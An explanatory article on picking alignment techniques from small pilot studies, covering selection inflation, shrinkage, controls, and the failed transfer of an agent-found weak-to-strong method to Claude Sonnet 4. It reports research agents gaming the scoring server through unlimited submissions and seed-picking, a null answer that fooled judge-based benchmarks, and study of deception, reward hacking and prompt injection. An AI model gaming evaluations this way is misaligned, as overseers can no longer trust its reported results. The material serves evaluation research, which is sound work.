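# Choosing alignment techniques from small pilot studies, and the controls needed before scaling them

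## How a pilot result leads to a decision to scale

An alignment technique is a method for making an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave as its developers and users intend. For example, it might teach a chatbot to stop agreeing with a user's false belief, or to refuse to help with a crime however the request is phrased. Researchers propose many more techniques than any laboratory can afford to try on its largest models, so they first run pilots, which are cheap trials that use a small model, a short training run or a narrow test. They use the results to decide whether to spend more on a technique. Only the few techniques with the best pilot scores move on to larger models and sometimes into the training of a commercial product.

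Medicine and education research work in much the same way. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) describes a common pipeline in which a small trial determines whether a treatment gets a larger follow-up trial, and the follow-up determines whether anyone adopts it. In these fields, as in AI, the gain in the pilot is often larger than the gain that comes later. This shortfall can have several unrelated causes, which call for different remedies.

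### Training and testing a language model

A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that developers set by training. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous body of general text. In fine-tuning, a far shorter stage that follows, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, or reward it numerically for good answers. Many alignment techniques are forms of fine-tuning. The target model is the model whose behaviour the researchers want to change.

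Training software shuffles the examples and often samples the model's practice answers at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model. How different depends on the test. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than expected if the seed had no effect; on a test of everyday reasoning, fewer did.

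A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A short program can score items that have one correct answer. Free-form answers need a reader, and because human readers are slow and expensive, researchers usually use a judge model, a second language model instructed to grade the first one's answers. The baseline is the score against which researchers measure a gain, usually the target model's score before they apply the technique. A held-out test is one that played no part in developing or choosing the technique, so a test stops being held out once someone uses it to choose between techniques.

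### From many candidates to one large run

Researchers usually start with a list of candidate techniques. They train a small model with each one for the same short time, score the resulting models on the same benchmark and rank them. They retest the leaders, preferably on a held-out test, and drop any technique that damages the model's general abilities. They then try the remaining techniques on a larger model. If that goes well, the laboratory pays for a large run. The list of candidates can be long. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents do the early steps and scored roughly 150 methods for each failure.

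Li and colleagues put this kind of sequence into a formula. The improvement that a pilot finally brings about is

Test₁ × Test₂ × (true average effect in the target population),

where each test counts as 1 if the treatment passes and 0 if it fails. The size of the pilot gain does not appear. A technique that scraped through its pilot and one that dominated it are worth the same if their true effects in use are the same.

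The formula also favours lenient pilots when the follow-up trial is very large and representative. Such a trial catches the false positives, so an inflated pilot score does little harm, and the worse mistake at the pilot stage is to discard a technique that works. This argument is incomplete for AI training, because the objective that Li and colleagues maximise leaves out the cost of the follow-up trial, which is the main reason for running pilots. A laboratory that can afford only three large runs does not want to use two of them on techniques that scored well in the pilot by luck.

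Social scientists are more cautious about what a pilot can do. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies*, a methods guide for field and survey experiments, recommends pilots for finding faults in questionnaires, procedures and measurements. It advises against using them to test hypotheses, because they usually have too few subjects to detect an effect reliably, and cites a warning that effect sizes estimated from small pilots are very noisy. Ranking alignment techniques by their pilot gains is close to what the guide advises against. AI researchers do have a large advantage over social scientists, because they can repeat a pilot overnight from exactly the same starting model.

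### What a measured gain contains

A gain of 12 points in a pilot has three parts:

observed gain = specific effect + generic effect + error.

The specific effect comes from what is distinctive about the technique, such as the content of its training examples or the behaviour it rewards. The generic effect is what any similar training would have done. For instance, fine-tuning on almost any tidy set of questions and answers may teach a model to end its answers in a clean format. If the scoring program checks for that format, the score rises regardless of what the examples were about. Error is the effect of chance on the score, through the choice of test items, the sampling of the model's answers and the training seed.

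For a decision about scale, only one of the three counts, and only in part:

value at scale = transfer × specific effect.

Transfer is how much of a real pilot effect remains on a larger model, on another dataset or in use. The part of a pilot result that comes from error has no value. The generic effect, which other fine-tuning would also produce, is real, but a laboratory can get it with fewer resources, and a commercial model has probably had most of the benefit already from its other fine-tuning. Even if no other training is planned, a generic effect is a reason to do some training, but not to prefer this technique over a simpler one.

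Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful retest reduces the leaderboard gain from 12 points to 7, and that training on irrelevant material produces 3 of those 7. The specific effect is then 4 points. If half of it survives on the large model, the laboratory gains 2 points, a sixth of the leaderboard figure. Nobody in this example was dishonest, and a report of "a 12-point gain over the untrained model" would have been accurate.

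### How far the best of many scores overstates the truth

Error is as likely to lower the score of a technique chosen in advance as to raise it. But when a team picks the technique with the highest of many noisy scores, that score will, on average, overstate the technique's true effect. The size of the overstatement is selection inflation, which statisticians call the winner's curse and decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even a decision-maker with unbiased estimates should expect the option that looks best to disappoint.

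The size of the effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Take 150 methods that are all equally good, and score each on 200 independent yes/no items that it gets right about half the time. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying the two gives an inflation of about 9 points. A leaderboard of 150 methods with no differences between them will thus typically show a leader 9 points above its true level, and a write-up of that leader would look like a discovery.

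Inflation grows quickly with the first few candidates and slowly after that. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a plain-language account of Smith and Winkler's result, quotes a textbook calculation that puts it at about 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and about 2 for thirty. Going from 30 candidates to 150 therefore adds little. Adding items does more to reduce inflation, although halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

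The assumption of independent items is too pessimistic in one respect. In practice all candidates answer the same 200 questions, and an unusually easy set lifts every score together without helping any one candidate to the top. Wang measured how much of the noise models share. Across many benchmarks he found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is roughly equal to the variance of one model's score:

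Var[A − B] ≈ Var[A].

If the two errors were independent, their difference would have twice the variance of either one. The rule gives the difference about half that, which implies a correlation of about one half. The part of the error that can change how candidates rank is then multiplied by √½, or 0.71. For 150 equally good methods, this reduces the inflation from about 9 points to between 6 and 7.

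| Equally good candidates | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, shared items (correlation ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 30 | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 150 | 9.4 points | 6.6 points |

(200 yes/no items, true score near 50%.)

Wang derived his rule from tests with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, and leaves open whether it holds for other kinds of test. The correlation could well be higher than one half for 150 fine-tuned versions of one small model, because they resemble each other more than models from different companies do. Wang also found that much of the remaining noise usually comes from the model answering the same question differently on different tries. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already recommended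 comparing two models question by question instead of by their overall averages, which takes advantage of the same correlation.

Other features of real tests increase the inflation. Safety benchmarks often contain several variations of each scenario, and five paraphrases of one scenario provide less information than five separate scenarios. If 200 items come from 40 scenarios and a model treats all paraphrases of a scenario alike, the standard error is 7.9 points instead of 3.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing, also from 2026, that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The paper also uses a null test as a safeguard, in which the researchers compare two samples from one unchanged model. Any difference is noise, and the researchers use its usual size to judge how large a gain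 must be before it means anything. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper describing software for such comparisons, one model's scores can differ between two evaluations by more than the reported gap between two different models.

One experiment shows the effect on a public ranking. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, and the votes produce a score for each model. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site they were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the better score would have gained four places without improving its model. Companies can also test many more than two candidates. The same paper counted 27 private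 variants that Meta had on the site in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models.

### Correcting a score by shrinkage

Inflation is largest when the candidates are equally good. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the bias is greatest when many close competitors contend for first place, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their own simulation figures confirms that the expected disappointment falls as the true values of the options move apart. Real techniques do differ, so subtracting 9 points from every winner would be too harsh. Shrinkage adjusts the correction to the case. It pulls an observed gain towards the average gain of all candidates, in proportion to the noise in the measurement:

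expected true gain = m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (observed gain − m).

Here m is the average true gain among the candidates, t is the standard deviation of their true gains, and s is the standard error of the measured gain. If the candidates hardly differ, t and the fraction are near zero, so the estimate is close to m. If the measurement is very precise, s is near zero and the estimate is close to the observed gain. The formula assumes that true gains and errors each follow a bell curve.

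With m = 0, t = 4, s = 3.5 and an observed gain of 12 points, the fraction is 16 / (16 + 12.25) = 0.57. The expected true gain is therefore about 6.8 points, a little over half of the observed gain.

Choosing the top candidate is still sensible, but planning for its full measured gain is a mistake. With the same t and s, and independent errors, the best of 150 candidates would show an average gain of about 14 points, of which 8 would be real. That is still much better than a randomly chosen candidate, which would bring no gain on average.

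Shrinkage leaves the order of candidates unchanged if noise is equal for all of them, as one reader pointed out in the discussion below *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, but it can change the order if noise differs. For example, a second candidate might have an observed gain of 9 points, compared with 12 for the first, but four times as many test items, so that its standard error is 1.75. Its expected true gain is about 7.6 points, higher than the first candidate's 6.8.

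Researchers who have kept every candidate's scores can estimate m as the average observed gain and t² as the variance of the observed gains minus s². If a published report describes only the winner, its readers can't make these estimates. When m is well above zero and nearly every candidate on a leaderboard helps, including ones with contradictory rationales, the shared gain may well be generic.

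Companies that run thousands of online experiments have more data for estimating the spread of true effects. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from past experiments at Meta, and also relaxes the bell-curve assumption so that very large observed gains shrink less. When m is zero, this version replaces t² with (observed gain² + t²)/4. In the example above, this gives 40 instead of 16, and an expected true gain of about 9.2 points instead of 6.8. The bell-curve assumption suits someone who thinks that most techniques help a little and none helps enormously, while someone who thinks that a rare technique works far better than the rest should be slower to discount an outlier. It is hard to say who is right without a record of past pilots and how they turned out.

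The result is at least as sensitive to the standard error, s. If the reported 3.5 points were 40% too small, the true standard error would be 5.8 points, and the expected gain would fall from 6.8 to 3.8 points. If the reported figure were 60% too small, the expected gain would be about 2 points.

Shrinkage also does not fully correct for the common practice of testing one change repeatedly and keeping only the successful tests. Mudd and colleagues distinguish this from testing many different changes, each in its own experiment. The shrinkage formula already allows for selection among different changes, but selection among repeated tests of the same change needs a further correction. An example is training one technique with ten seeds and entering the best result on the leaderboard, when the honest entry is the average of the ten.

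### Repeating the pilot at the same size

When a technique gains 12 points on a small model and 3 on a large one, researchers tend to say that it "regressed at scale". The drop has two possible explanations. Chance may have inflated the pilot result, in which case repeating the pilot would likely have shown a smaller gain. Or the technique may really have gained 12 points on the small model but have less effect on the large one. Researchers can't tell which happened from the large run alone, because both the model size and the random variation in the score changed between the two runs.

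Researchers can repeat the pilot at its original size to tell whether the gain shrank because of selection or because it transferred poorly to the larger model. They train the small model again with new seeds and score it on new items of the same kind. Any drop in the repeat is due to selection, and any further drop on the larger model is due to transfer. For example, if the gain is 12 points in the pilot, 7 in the repeat and 3 on the larger model, selection accounts for 5 of the 9 lost points and transfer for 4.

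A repeat of the pilot should retrain the model with new seeds, because scoring the old weights again leaves luck in the training seed in the result. The seed's effect on those weights is real, but only the recipe will be scaled up. The new test items should come from the same source as the old ones, since switching to another benchmark would make the comparison depend on transfer again. The repeat must also be more precise than the pilot. With another 200 items and a single seed, the difference between two measurements has a standard error of about 5 points, so a fall from 12 to 7 could easily be chance. The untrained model needs a new measurement too. If its first score happened to be low, every candidate's gain was too large by the same amount, and comparing the candidates would not have revealed the error.

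Simulations support measuring the winner on data that wasn't used to choose it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares correction methods for randomized experiments. The methods that chose the winner on one part of the data and measured it on another brought the bias close to zero, but they left a smaller sample for each step. When one candidate was far ahead, the bias was already small, and correcting for it mostly added noise. Smaller samples are less of a problem in AI pilots than in medicine, because new test items and training runs cost much less than new patients.

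If a repeat is impossible, the interval around the winner's score has to widen. The crudest method requires the intervals for all 150 candidates to contain their true scores at the same time. In the example, this widens the usual ±7 points to nearly ±13, so a gain of 12 would no longer be distinguishable from zero. Zrnic and Fithian's method gives a narrower interval when most competitors are clearly behind, and approaches the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead.

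The two diagnoses call for different next steps. Selection calls for more items and more seeds on the same small model. Poor transfer calls for pilots on larger models or on tasks closer to real use, and more precision on the small model won't help. A team that mistakes selection for poor transfer may conclude that small-model results don't predict large-model results, when its small-model result was never real. Li and colleagues reach a related conclusion from theory. They find that the best design depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio in very small pilots, and on the mismatch between the pilot sample and the eventual population in large ones. With a tiny budget, their best design recruits from a single homogeneous group. By analogy, a very short AI pilot may do better with one type of test item than with a few items of each of ten types, although its result should not then be generalized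 to all ten.

### Controls and the explanations they remove

Repeating a pilot helps show whether its result was luck, but a technique that works only because any training would have worked will get the same score each time. Separating the technique's own effect from the effect of training in general requires comparison runs, called controls.

| Control | What the researchers run | Rival explanation it removes |
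|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | The target model before the technique, on the same items | The model already behaved this well |
| Placebo training | Training of the same kind and length, with content or rewards that carry no information about the desired behaviour | Any training of this sort would have raised the score |
| Matched random control | A randomly chosen intervention of the same size, such as deleting equally many training examples at random | Any disturbance of this size would have had the effect |
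| Null model | A system that ignores the task, such as one that always gives the same answer | The test awards points for nothing |
| Best existing method | The strongest known technique, with the same budget and the same effort at tuning | A method already available would have done as well |

Pilots nearly always include a comparison with the untrained model, which rules out only the least interesting rival explanation, that the model would have scored as well without the technique. Placebo training takes as much compute as one more candidate, which is little on a list of 150. Its score is as noisy as any other, so it needs as many seeds as the technique it is compared with. Otherwise, a placebo that scores well by chance can lead researchers to reject a good technique. A matched random control serves the same purpose for techniques that edit a model or its data without adding a training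 run. The comparison with the best existing method can easily be unfair, because researchers tend to spend more time adjusting their own technique than somebody else's.

A null model gives the same answer to every question, so it can be used to test whether a benchmark gives high scores to useless answers. In the best-known example, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng et al., 2024) tested a null model with an irrelevant answer on three popular chat benchmarks that relied on judge models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, it reached a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for answer length. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These were top-ranked results at the time. The experiment shows that a high score on those benchmarks did not prove that a model's answers were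 useful. It does not show that ordinary models earned their scores by exploiting the judges, because the researchers designed the null model's answer for that purpose.

Newer test designs depend less on a single judge's preference. Chen and colleagues score each alignment failure on several benchmarks, some of which use fixed rules instead of a judge. They also disqualify any method that significantly lowers the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, a check that a constant answer would fail. Work on the judges has also advanced. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 method by Feng and colleagues for calibrating an imperfect AI judge before using it to certify a low failure rate. These advances don't establish that the three benchmarks from 2024 no longer give a constant answer a high score, and only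 a new attempt on their current versions would settle that. Safety tests have a simpler null model, one that refuses every request. It needs no design work and gets a perfect score on any benchmark that counts only harmful answers.

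## Weak-to-strong training methods that did not carry over to a production model

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technique that had worked in a small pilot made almost no difference on its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4. AI agents had developed the technique on two small public models, where it closed more than three quarters of the accuracy gap the researchers were targeting. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a shorter summary for general readers.

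### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell which answer is better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen once models produce work that people can't check, such as a million lines of complicated code. They couldn't test this directly, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the superhuman model.

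Their procedure has three training runs. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels, which makes it the weak supervisor, and use it to label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how accurate it can be with perfect supervision. They call this accuracy the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

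PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student that matches the ceiling model. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 0.5. Later papers, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), use the same procedure and score.

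The training rewards the student for copying the supervisor's mistakes, so it isn't obvious that PGR should ever be above 0. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform. Their students almost always beat their supervisors, but by amounts that varied widely between tasks. On 22 public language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the task closest to alignment work, predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth.

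Model size also affected which method worked best. Burns and colleagues tried rewarding the student for confident predictions even when these contradicted the weak labels. With smaller students, this worked slightly worse than training on the weak labels alone. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, so researchers who tested only small students would have rejected a method that worked very well on large ones. EleutherAI later tested the same idea with a supervisor of 0.5 billion weights and a student of 8 billion. It helped on 16 of 21 datasets, but this result was too weak to rule out chance.

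### How a small gap magnifies noise

PGR divides the student's gain over its supervisor by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so it is noisier when that gap is small. On a 1,000-item test, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, an error of 1.4 points in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.07. If they score 70% and 74%, the same error changes it by 0.35, and a useless method could easily appear to recover a third of the gap.

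The supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling are noisy measurements too. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 73%, and the true ceiling is 74%, so PGR is 0.75. If the measured ceiling were 1.4 points too low, PGR would be 1.15, and if it were 1.4 points too high, PGR would be 0.56. Such an error doesn't change the ranking of methods on one dataset, because they all share the same supervisor and ceiling. But it distorts comparisons between datasets, and it can make an ordinary method look nearly perfect.

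Very small gaps occur in practice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports strong ceilings of only 7.4% and 12.6%, so the gaps can't have been larger than that. The paper treats PGR as invalid where the supervisor outperforms the ceiling model. EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets because every model scored nearly perfectly on them, leaving no gap to recover.

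### The pilot with nine AI agents

Wen and colleagues used two public models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (0.5 billion weights) as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion) as the student. They chose this pair because their accuracy gap was substantial and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The text of their post gives PGR without the accuracies used to calculate it, so readers can't convert the results into percentage points.

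They built three datasets. Every item has two possible answers, and each dataset has a second test set that differs from the training data.

| Dataset | What the model has to judge | Training data and first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two chatbot answers is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 |
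| Coding | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. The first simply trained the student on the weak labels, and the second used only the labels the supervisor was confident about. The third was an unsupervised method that starts from the student's own predictions, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques for the supervisor. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preference.

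Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem as research agents. Each had a separate computing environment and the code for the existing methods, and all nine shared their findings and programs. They could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preference within five days, after 800 cumulative hours of work and at a cost of about $18,000.

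People contributed to this result by giving each agent a different research direction, though a short and vague one. In *Import AI 454*, Clark quotes the example of combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing answers out of a model without using labels. When the agents started without such directions, they soon converged on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human baseline.

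The human baseline is a useful control because it includes plain training on the weak labels, so the agents' lead can't come from the generic effect of fine-tuning on this data. It is less even as a comparison of researchers, because two people tuned existing methods for a week while nine agents invented new ones for 800 hours. The baseline also doesn't control for combining models, which often raises accuracy whatever the training method. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 models with different seeds. A fairer comparison would combine the predictions of 16 plainly trained students.

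### A method that models the supervisor's mistakes

The method that the researchers later tried on Sonnet 4 had a PGR of 0.78 in the pilot. It treats each weak label as unreliable evidence about a correct label that nobody has observed. The statistical procedure behind it, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between two estimates. It estimates the correct labels from the supervisor's error rates, and then estimates the error rates again from the new labels. On chat preference, the method works as follows:

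1. Before any fine-tuning, a program prompts the strong model to choose between two chat answers, A and B. It repeats this with several prompts and with the answers in both orders. Each time it records the margin, which is the log-probability of choosing A minus that of choosing B.
2. The program turns the margins into a prior, the probability that A is better before it takes the weak label into account. It also records how much the margins vary, how confident the supervisor was, and whether the two models agree.
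3. From these features it estimates how often the supervisor would choose A when A is better, and how often when B is better. It picks the error rates that make the actual weak labels most probable, so it needs no correct labels.
4. Using Bayes' rule, it combines the prior with the weak label into a new label that expresses a probability, such as "70% A". Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the new label stays close to the prior.
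5. It fine-tunes the student on the new labels, uses the student's predictions to improve the estimated error rates, and calculates the labels again. It does this twice.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first step. Suppose that the weak label for one pair is B. For pairs of this kind, the supervisor chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. If the strong model's prior for A is 0.8, the new probability that A is better is

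(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70,

and the method overturns the weak label. If the prior is 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.36, and the label remains B. With these error rates, the prior must exceed 0.64 before the label changes. If the strong model's margins were near zero for every pair, the method would amount to little more than plain training on softened weak labels.

### Transfer to mathematics and coding

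Before the production trial, Wen and colleagues used the same two small models to test whether the agents' methods worked on other data. They applied two methods from the chat pilot to the mathematics and coding datasets. They allowed themselves to retune numerical settings, but not to add or remove parts of a method.

According to Anthropic, the method with the best chat score reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on predictions the strong model made before fine-tuning, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

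An entirely new dataset was a harder test than the second test set within each dataset. On mathematics and coding, Wen and colleagues found that methods that exploited accidental patterns in the training data also did well on the second test set, because it contained the same patterns. They therefore ran the agents' search only on chat preference data, and they recommend testing any agent-discovered method on data from other sources.

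### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

For the production trial, the researchers applied the EM method to Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences between chat answers. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective in its summary, and Clark repeats the description. Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas, which fits its PGR of 0.78 better, since the best method had 0.97. The method with the best scores on chat, mathematics and coding was therefore never tried on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues also don't identify the EM method as either of the two they tested on mathematics and coding, so there may be no evidence that it worked on any data other than the pilot's.

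The production result also does not show that PGR fell from 0.78 to zero, because it is measured in points on an evaluation and Wen and colleagues report no strong ceiling for Sonnet 4. A gain of 0.5 points would be a PGR of 0.25 if the gap to be closed was 2 points, but only 0.025 if it was 20. Noise makes even the 0.5 uncertain in both directions, and the figure is probably a little too high because it comes from the best configuration. The trial does rule out a gain large enough to stand out from the noise, which a laboratory would have hoped for after such a pilot.

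### Why the gain disappeared

Wen and colleagues attributed the problem to the first step of the method, where the base model's margins between the two answers were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. This explanation has the most direct support because the researchers observed the weak margins in the trial itself. The problem also resembles the failure on coding, where a method depended on predictions that the strong model could not make accurately. However, the explanation does not show why the margins were weak.

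The researchers suspect poor elicitation, meaning that Sonnet 4's base model could have distinguished better answers from worse ones if they had prompted it differently. They had only made it choose between A and B in a single token, the unit of text that a model produces in one step. They had not tried letting it reason first or scoring the probability of longer continuations. Burns and colleagues' results on seven language tasks provide some indirect support, since prompting alone worked poorly for most model sizes but became competitive with fine-tuning for the largest models. It would also be surprising if a commercial model were less able to distinguish better answers from worse ones than a model with 4 billion weights.

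However, those seven tasks were public benchmarks, and Burns and colleagues warn that similar questions probably occurred in the pretraining text. Comparing two competent chat answers may be harder, whatever the prompt. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised elicitation and other techniques for steering models on tasks that people cannot supervise. Their datasets were designed to present three realistic difficulties, and no technique performed reliably on all three. Better prompting might therefore help on Sonnet 4 without being enough to make the method work.

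A third possibility is that the method relied on features of the pilot's data. Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular datasets and models used to develop them. EleutherAI's results make this plausible. None of the several modifications of weak-to-strong training it tried helped consistently across its datasets. Some of the modifications removed training examples whose weak labels disagreed with those of similar examples in the strong model's internal representation. One of the agents' methods selects examples partly on the same principle and had a PGR of 0.75 in the pilot. The models and details differ, so this is not a failed replication, but it shows how much the value of such an idea can vary with the setting. For the EM method, this explanation is hard to separate from the first, since informative margins may be the feature that the pilot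 data had and the production data lacked.

### How much of the pilot score was luck

Selection inflation could also have contributed. The agents could submit predictions without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods. Some agents also selected among seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds and used the best-scoring one to train the next generation.

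Choosing seeds in this way inflates the score, and each choice also passes a little information about the correct labels into training, because the server uses those labels to calculate PGR. The training is supposed to work without them. When Burns and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked, PGR rose by about 0.15 on language tasks and 0.05 on ChatGPT preferences. They also checked their own methods against correct labels many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

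How much luck could have raised the agents' scores depends on the gap in accuracy, which is unreported. Training runs took under two hours, so the agents could have made several hundred submissions in 800 hours. If 400 submissions were equally good, the best score would be about 3 standard errors above its true value. On a 1,000-item test with a gap of 20 points, this would raise PGR by about 0.2, or 0.15 after the correction for shared test items, which is far too little to explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.78. With a gap of 4 points, the corrected figure would be about 0.75, enough to explain the whole improvement. Wen and colleagues describe the gap as substantial, which makes the smaller figure more likely, although this calculation omits the variation added by seed-picking.

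The result on mathematics is stronger evidence, because luck with the chat test items can't explain why the best chat method reached 0.94 on a different dataset. A large part of that method's effect must therefore be real. There is no such evidence for the EM method. Selection may have raised its pilot score considerably, but it can't have caused the weak margins on Sonnet 4, because these came from a model that had not yet been trained with the method. Some of the 0.78 may have come from selection, and the rest may have depended on a signal that was missing in production.

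The agents also found other ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The authors had predicted none of them, and Anthropic says it disqualified the entries it detected. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limits were very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. A final test kept separate from the benchmarks the agents optimise is more practical, and Chen and colleagues used one in the August 2026 study.

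### Runs that would separate the explanations

The researchers changed the model, the data and the training infrastructure between the pilot and the production trial, and didn't repeat the pilot. Four further runs would help separate the effects of these changes from those of selection.

| Further run | What it would decide |
|---|---|
| Repeat the EM method on the small models, with new seeds and new chat items | How much of the PGR of 0.78 came from selection |
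| Apply the EM method to the small models, using the production data | Whether the change of data is enough to remove the gain |
| Apply the EM method to Sonnet 4, using the pilot's chat data | Whether the change of model is enough to remove the gain |
| Let Sonnet 4's base model reason before it chooses, and compare its choices with known preferences in the production data | Whether better elicitation produces a usable signal |

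The last of these takes the least compute because it involves no training. If the choices became much more accurate, the researchers could put the new margins into the EM method and repeat the production trial. A clear gain would confirm their suspicion about elicitation. If the choices remained poor under every reasonable prompt, there would be little point in testing the method on this data again, however well it had done in the pilot. A laboratory could run the same check on a few hundred labelled pairs before adapting any method of this kind to its production systems.

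Repeating the pilot is also quick, at less than two hours per training run. The run that changes only the data and the run that changes only the model would matter most if the repeated score stayed close to 0.78. Sonnet 4 would also need its own strong ceiling in these runs so that researchers can compare its gains with those of the small models.

Wen and colleagues point out that small pilots can also make ideas look worse than they are. Ideas that involved reinforcement learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed in their pilot because the small models lacked the necessary abilities. The agents had reason to abandon those ideas, although some might have worked on Sonnet 4.

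## An automated search for fixes to ten alignment failures

In a second automated search, from August 2026, Chen and colleagues had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small public models. The team included Wen and Kirchner, who had also worked on the weak-to-strong pilot. The agents improved the scores for all ten, and nearly all of the improvements also appeared in tests the agents had never seen. One version of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title of another version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

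### The search loop

For each failure, four agents first survey the literature and write short guides to reproducing existing methods. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores level off. In each round, a research agent goes through these steps:

1. It reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods.
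2. It describes its first choice in a short paper that contains no results. The system freezes this paper, so the agent can't change its reasoning after seeing the score.
3. It submits its code to a monitor, which rejects methods that use benchmark data, or training examples written by the agent or by a larger model.
4. It trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, a processor for AI work.
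5. It sends the trained model to a separate evaluator, and the score goes to a leaderboard that all five agents can read.

The agents know which benchmarks count and how the untrained model scored on each, but they never see the test items.

The search's winning method against deception collects the model's own answers to neutral questions and trains it to give the same answers under pressure. Before this training, the model, Gemma-2-2B, answered factual questions correctly but contradicted itself when a user offered a tip for a different answer or planted a false statement in a text that the model had to continue. The training could teach the model to contradict everything, so the method adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the planted statement is true. The model has to affirm the true statement and correct the false one. The training set has only 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

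| Failure | Behaviour | Target model | Methods tried | Headroom closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
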